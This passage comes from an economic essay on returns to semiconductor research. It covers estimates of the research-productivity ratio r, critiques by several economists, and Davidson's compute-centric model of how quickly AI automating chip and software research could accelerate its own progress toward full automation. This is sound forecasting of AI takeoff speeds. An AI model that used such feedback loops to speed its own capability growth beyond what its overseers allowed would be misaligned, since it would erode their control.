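The third objection is that β may rise as transistors approach physical limits. The equation treats β as fixed, and an average over 43 years would hide a late increase. With effort still growing at 6.7 percent a year, the ratio would fall to 3.4 if the doubling time lengthened to three years and to 2.1 if it lengthened to five. The objection does little to weaken the historical estimate, but it is a strong reason against projecting that estimate far ahead.

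Rising research costs are not enough to show that β has increased. The industry analyst Hutcheson (2025), in *The R&D Crisis redux*, recalls warning about 20 years earlier that chip research was growing by 12 percent a year and sales by only 6 percent. Firms coped through collaboration and mergers, but Hutcheson sees little room for more mergers. Even with a constant β, though, research effort must keep growing exponentially, and costs will grow faster than sales whenever sales growth is slower. This gap could slow the growth of research effort, which would slow progress even if r stayed at 5.

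### Disputes over what falling productivity means

Several economists reject the idea that falling research productivity means ideas are running out. Most of their evidence concerns the wider economy, and it affects the chip estimate less than their papers' titles suggest.

Growiec and colleagues, who blame a shortage of research equipment, estimate that the elasticity of substitution between equipment and researchers is 0.7 to 0.8. A value below 1 means the two are poor substitutes. In their US data, patent applications per effective researcher rose by 0.7 percent a year. But productivity fell by 1.6 percent a year when they measured new patents as a percentage of those already in force, which is closer to Bloom and colleagues' definition.

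These data cover the whole economy, but if equipment is equally scarce in chip research, doubling only the number of researchers would bring less progress than r implies.

Fort and colleagues studied American firms in all industries and found that the link between research and patents has strengthened. In 1977, a 1 percent rise in a firm's research spending was associated with a 0.26 percent rise in its patents. By 2016, the associated rise was 0.48 percent. This is only weak evidence about chips in particular.

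Their criticism of the method does apply to chips. They point out that Bloom and colleagues can always match the data by choosing a different β for each sector and period. The value of 0.2 comes from the same growth rates it is then used to explain, so the match is not evidence that the equation is right. A proper test would estimate β from one period and use it to predict another.

In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) found that the returns to research in US manufacturing roughly doubled between the 1970s and 2018. They define returns as the extra revenue a firm earns from a larger stock of research, which is a different quantity from r. They suggest that research has become more effective, but that rivals' innovations now make each firm's products obsolete sooner. Manufacturing includes chipmakers, but the result is an average across the whole sector. A firm can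 also gain revenue by taking customers from a rival, which doesn't affect how fast the technology advances.

Ando and colleagues also ask why managers have not reacted if research productivity is falling as fast as Bloom and colleagues report. In the chip industry, however, Hutcheson warned about research costs, and firms noticed the problem but kept spending because demand for better chips was growing.

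Ricón suggests that steady progress has always needed exponentially growing inputs, and this applies to semiconductors. His suggestion is compatible with the estimate of r, since any β above zero means that steady growth needs rising effort. His Nintil post quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who thinks this pattern "ought to be our null hypothesis". Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the 2017 paper, similarly asks why the benchmark should be constant percentage growth from constant effort.

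The suggestion does not explain the size of β. Ricón asks why research problems should get harder faster than researchers' tools improve. Chips are a good test case because engineers design new chips on computers that use the previous generation. The estimate of 0.2 already includes the help from better computers, so it measures how much harder each doubling became even with the improved tools.

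## Hardware returns in models of AI takeoff

If AI systems did some of the chip research, better chips would also add researchers, because the same budget would run more AI. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) includes this feedback loop in an economic model called the Full Takeoff Model. Davidson used the model to estimate how long it would take to go from AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. In the median simulation, this took about three years. Epoch AI coded the model and ran the simulations. Its paper *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where readers can change the model's assumptions.

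The model advances in small time steps. At each step, the size of the largest AI training run determines which tasks AI can do. That size depends on the money spent, the efficiency of the software and the FLOP each dollar buys. AI that can do research tasks then works alongside people and equipment in hardware research, which raises FLOP per dollar. Better hardware makes the next training run larger, so AI can take over more tasks. It also lets developers run more copies of existing AI.

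Human spending drives most of the progress at first. Davidson assumes that spending on hardware research grows by about 4 percent a year after inflation until AI can automate about 6 percent of cognitive tasks. Companies and governments then "wake up" to the value of AI, and growth rises to 17 percent. Between 2016 and 2021, research spending grew by 17 percent a year at ASML and 19 percent at Nvidia. US chip firms together raised theirs by almost 10 percent in 2025, before adjusting for inflation, which is between Davidson's two rates.

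The model also caps this spending. Davidson's summary puts the cap at 1 percent of world GDP, while the longer *Takeoff speeds report* puts it at 3 percent, or about $2.5 trillion a year. Either way, spending could rise more than tenfold from the roughly $70 billion the industry spent when Davidson was writing.

Faster growth in spending would take years to have its full effect, because r applies to cumulative research. If growth in annual spending suddenly rose from 5 to 17 percent, growth in cumulative spending would pass 10 percent only after about eight years. If cumulative spending eventually grew by 17 percent a year, FLOP per dollar would grow by about 88 percent a year and double roughly every nine months.

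### The historical data behind the model

Davidson's best guess for r is 5.2. The *Takeoff speeds report* divides growth in FLOP per dollar by growth in cumulative research spending over several periods:

| Period | r | Growth in FLOP per dollar per year | Growth in cumulative research per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
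| GPUs only, 2006–2022 | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

The spending data come from Bloom and colleagues. Davidson used their narrow count of semiconductor research, including equipment makers, and extended it past 2015 at its recent rate of growth. Davidson's best guess is the GPU figure, but he thinks the true value could be higher if returns recover towards their long-run average, or lower if they have worsened since 2018.

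The transistor data also gave an r of 5.2 for the 18-fold rise in effort, but the match with Davidson's estimate is a coincidence. That calculation measured progress by transistor density, counted a broader range of research, and divided spending by wages. Davidson measured progress by price-performance and adjusted spending only for inflation.

Adjusting the chip spending for inflation rather than wages matters when estimating what extra AI researchers would achieve. Elsewhere Davidson assumes that researchers' real pay rises by 2 percent a year. Dividing the spending by pay that rises at that rate would raise r to roughly 7 or 8.

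Davidson makes one large downward adjustment to r for the future. It falls by an equal amount with each tenfold gain in FLOP per dollar, until it reaches zero at a physical limit. When Davidson was writing, a dollar spent renting an Nvidia A100 AI chip bought about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP per dollar, r would fall by about 0.7 for each tenfold gain. Davidson found that a limit at or above this level made little difference to the results.

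Returns to hardware research may fall more sharply over the next few years than a smooth decline implies. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* cites a 2022 industry roadmap that projected miniaturisation would slow and level off around 2028. Designers can still improve chips in other ways, such as specialising them for AI, but the historical estimates of r come mostly from decades when transistors were shrinking quickly. Davidson did not investigate how long the current technology could keep improving, and notes that a new one might progress faster or slower.

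The model's results are not very sensitive to hardware returns. Davidson moved each parameter in turn from a cautious value to an aggressive one and listed the seven that mattered most for takeoff speed. The penalty for doing research in parallel, which λ measures, came third and software returns came fourth, but hardware returns were not among the seven. One likely reason is that hardware research acts too slowly to change much in a takeoff lasting about three years.

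### When hardware progress would accelerate

Suppose that AI does all hardware research and that its developers spend a fixed amount on computing. Each doubling of FLOP per dollar then doubles the number of AI researchers. With r at 5 and λ at 1, the next doubling also takes about 15 percent more research. Each doubling would therefore take about 57 percent as long as the one before.

The idea production function gives the general rule. If research effort S is proportional to the level of technology A, then

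growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1. If r is below 1, research gets harder faster than the AI workforce grows, and progress slows.

AI would probably supply only part of the research input. If its share is a and everything else stays fixed, effort grows in proportion to A^a, and the condition becomes

a × r > 1

With r at 5, AI's share must be above 0.2 for progress to accelerate, and just above that threshold the acceleration is very weak. If λ is 1, each doubling would take 97 percent as long as the one before at a share of 0.25, and 71 percent as long at a share of 0.7.

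Davidson assumes that physical equipment accounts for 30 percent of hardware research, so AI's share would be 0.7 once it could do all the cognitive work. Multiplying that share by an r of 5.2 gives 3.6, well above the threshold of 1. AI would pass the threshold after taking over about 27 percent of the cognitive work. If r fell as hardware approached a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP per dollar, the product would stay above 1 until FLOP per dollar had risen about 250,000-fold.

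Hardware progress could speed up before AI reached the threshold, because human spending might also be rising. Davidson estimates that once AI had automated about 25 percent of cognitive tasks, it would add more to the growth of research effort than people did. This estimate assumes that the computing power available to AI, adjusted for better software, doubles each year.

### A tenfold jump in research

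A value of r above 1 does not determine how fast progress would be. Suppose r is 5, density is initially doubling every two years, and research effort jumps tenfold and stays there.

If research effort rose tenfold and λ were 1, density would at first double every 2.4 months. The first five doublings would take about 17 months, and the pace would then be half what it was at the start. With λ at 0.7, the same rise in effort would make progress only five times as fast, so density would at first double every 4.8 months and would double about three times in 17 months.

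In both cases density would double 16.6 times, a 100,000-fold gain, before the pace fell back to one doubling every two years. This would take 13 years if λ is 1 and about 16.5 years if λ is 0.7. In this simple model, the historical ratio therefore determines how much progress the extra research would bring, but not how quickly it would come.

One objection is that the chip industry has never experienced such a jump in research effort. Its effort grew by about 7 percent a year, so the data contain little evidence about λ. Davidson's rough best guess for λ is two thirds. A lower λ leaves the model's forecast for steady growth unchanged, but it lengthens the lag between faster spending and faster progress. Davidson also considered a sudden doubling of research spending and doubted that the industry could use that much money well.

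AI researchers might avoid some of these problems. Companies would not have to recruit and train them one by one, and they might think much faster than people do. With λ at two thirds, 1,000 people working in parallel would achieve about 100 times as much as one person, while one AI thinking 1,000 times as fast as a person could achieve 1,000 times as much if nothing else held it back. Davidson allows for a tenfold gain of this kind. In chip research, though, a fast AI would still have to wait for materials tests and trial production runs.

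### Equipment and factories

The need for equipment limits how much AI labour could speed up hardware research. Davidson estimates that unlimited AI labour with no additional equipment would make hardware research about 100 times as fast, but calls this a wild guess. The 30 percent share for equipment comes from data on research in general, and the share may be higher for chip research.

The limit is very sensitive to how easily AI labour can replace equipment. With equipment at 30 percent of research costs, Growiec and colleagues' elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 gives a maximum speedup of 17-fold to 120-fold. If equipment made up half of the costs, the maximum would be 5-fold to 16-fold. Companies could raise these limits by building more equipment, but that would take time.

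The threshold of 0.2 may also be too low for the same reason. It is based on a fixed AI share of the research input, but when two inputs are poor substitutes, one becomes less important as it becomes more abundant. A shortage of equipment could therefore push a × r below 1 as AI labour grew, even if r did not change.

Manufacturers then have to turn the research into chips. The model's default delay between a new design and its commercial release is one year. This is a compromise between almost no delay for designs that existing factories can make and the roughly two and a half years Davidson expects for designs that need a new factory. A large, sudden improvement might take longer, because toolmakers such as ASML might have to expand their own factories first.

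Even after release, a better chip design adds computing power only as factories make chips that use it. Suppose factories make half as many chips each year as are already in use, the ratio in the *Takeoff speeds report*. If a new design doubled the speed of each chip, total computing power after a year of production would be only a third higher than with the old design.

The AI boom has shortened this delay. Epoch AI estimates that raw AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which implies that about 60 percent of it was less than a year old. At that rate of expansion, doubling the speed of new chips would make total capacity after a year about 60 percent higher than it would otherwise be. The delay would lengthen again if chip production grew more slowly.

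Davidson's model probably underestimates how much AI would help to expand chip production. It concentrates AI labour on hardware and software research, while chip manufacturing speeds up only as much as the wider economy. Epoch AI's later model, *GATE*, covers production in more detail. In a review, Ryan Greenblatt said one of its main strengths was that it models companies investing their earnings from AI automation in more chip factories. More factories would increase computing power even if chip designs stopped improving, so their effect is separate from r.

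### Comparison with software returns

Returns to software research appear lower and are much less certain. Davidson's best guess is an r of 1.25. Davidson started with a 52 percent annual gain in the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms and a 20 percent annual rise in computer vision research, which give a ratio of about 2.5. Davidson then halved that ratio, partly because researchers can make faster progress on a familiar benchmark than on the harder problem of building AI that can do any cognitive task.

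The simulations used values from 0.8 to 5, so some fell below the threshold of 1. Erdil and colleagues' interval for computer vision also includes values above and below 1, and their fitted estimate for Stockfish is below 1. Historical data put hardware returns well above the threshold, while software returns could be on either side of it.

Software could still improve faster, because developers can install a better algorithm on every suitable chip they already own and use the extra computing power for the next round of research almost immediately. A hardware loop has to wait for factories, however high r is. Davidson expects software efficiency to double within a month or so of AI becoming able to do all cognitive tasks, although a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow this down.

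The two kinds of progress also reinforce each other. If AI does all software research and a share a of hardware research, and the number of chips is fixed, the condition for acceleration is roughly

software r + a × hardware r > 1

With Davidson's best guesses, the sum is 1.25 + 3.6, or about 4.9. Hardware contributes about three quarters of it, so the combined loop would accelerate even if software returns were well below 1. But the condition leaves out manufacturing delays, and the hardware part of the loop could take years to start.

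In the simulations, hardware and software progress accelerate together. Five years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks, the median doubling time is 2.7 years for FLOP per dollar and 2.4 years for software efficiency. One year before, the medians are 0.3 and 0.2 years. FLOP per dollar describes newly designed chips, so the total computing power in use would rise more slowly.

### What happens if research stops growing

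The same equation predicts that hardware progress will slow if research spending stops growing. Davidson's data contain a partial example. Growth in cumulative research fell from 8.5 percent a year in 1970–2008 to 5.4 percent in 2008–2018, while growth in FLOP per dollar fell from 61 to 23 percent a year. If r had stayed at 7.1, slower research growth alone would have reduced progress to about 38 percent a year. This accounts for about three fifths of the slowdown, and the remainder implies that r also fell.

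Davidson expected progress to keep slowing through the 2020s unless AI led companies to invest more. Annual spending had been growing by about 4 percent, and growth in cumulative spending was gradually falling towards that rate. If cumulative spending grew by 4 percent a year, with an r of 5.2, FLOP per dollar would double every 3.3 years.

If research spending stopped growing, hardware progress would slow gradually. If cumulative research has been growing by 5 percent a year, it equals about 20 years of research at the current level. With flat annual spending, cumulative research would take 20 years to double, and FLOP per dollar would double about five times in that period. Over the following 20 years, FLOP per dollar would double only three times. If cumulative research had kept growing by 5 percent a year, FLOP per dollar would have doubled seven or eight times in each period.

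This forecast depends on which research matters for AI chips. Davidson counted about $80 billion of semiconductor research for 2022, but estimated that research aimed at AI chips was only a few billion dollars. That smaller field could grow quickly even if the industry's total spending did not, and price-performance for AI could then improve faster for a while. Davidson expects the AI-chip figure to be a better guide in the short run, when designers can adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI. Over longer periods, AI chips would depend more on research across the whole industry and in fields such as materials science.
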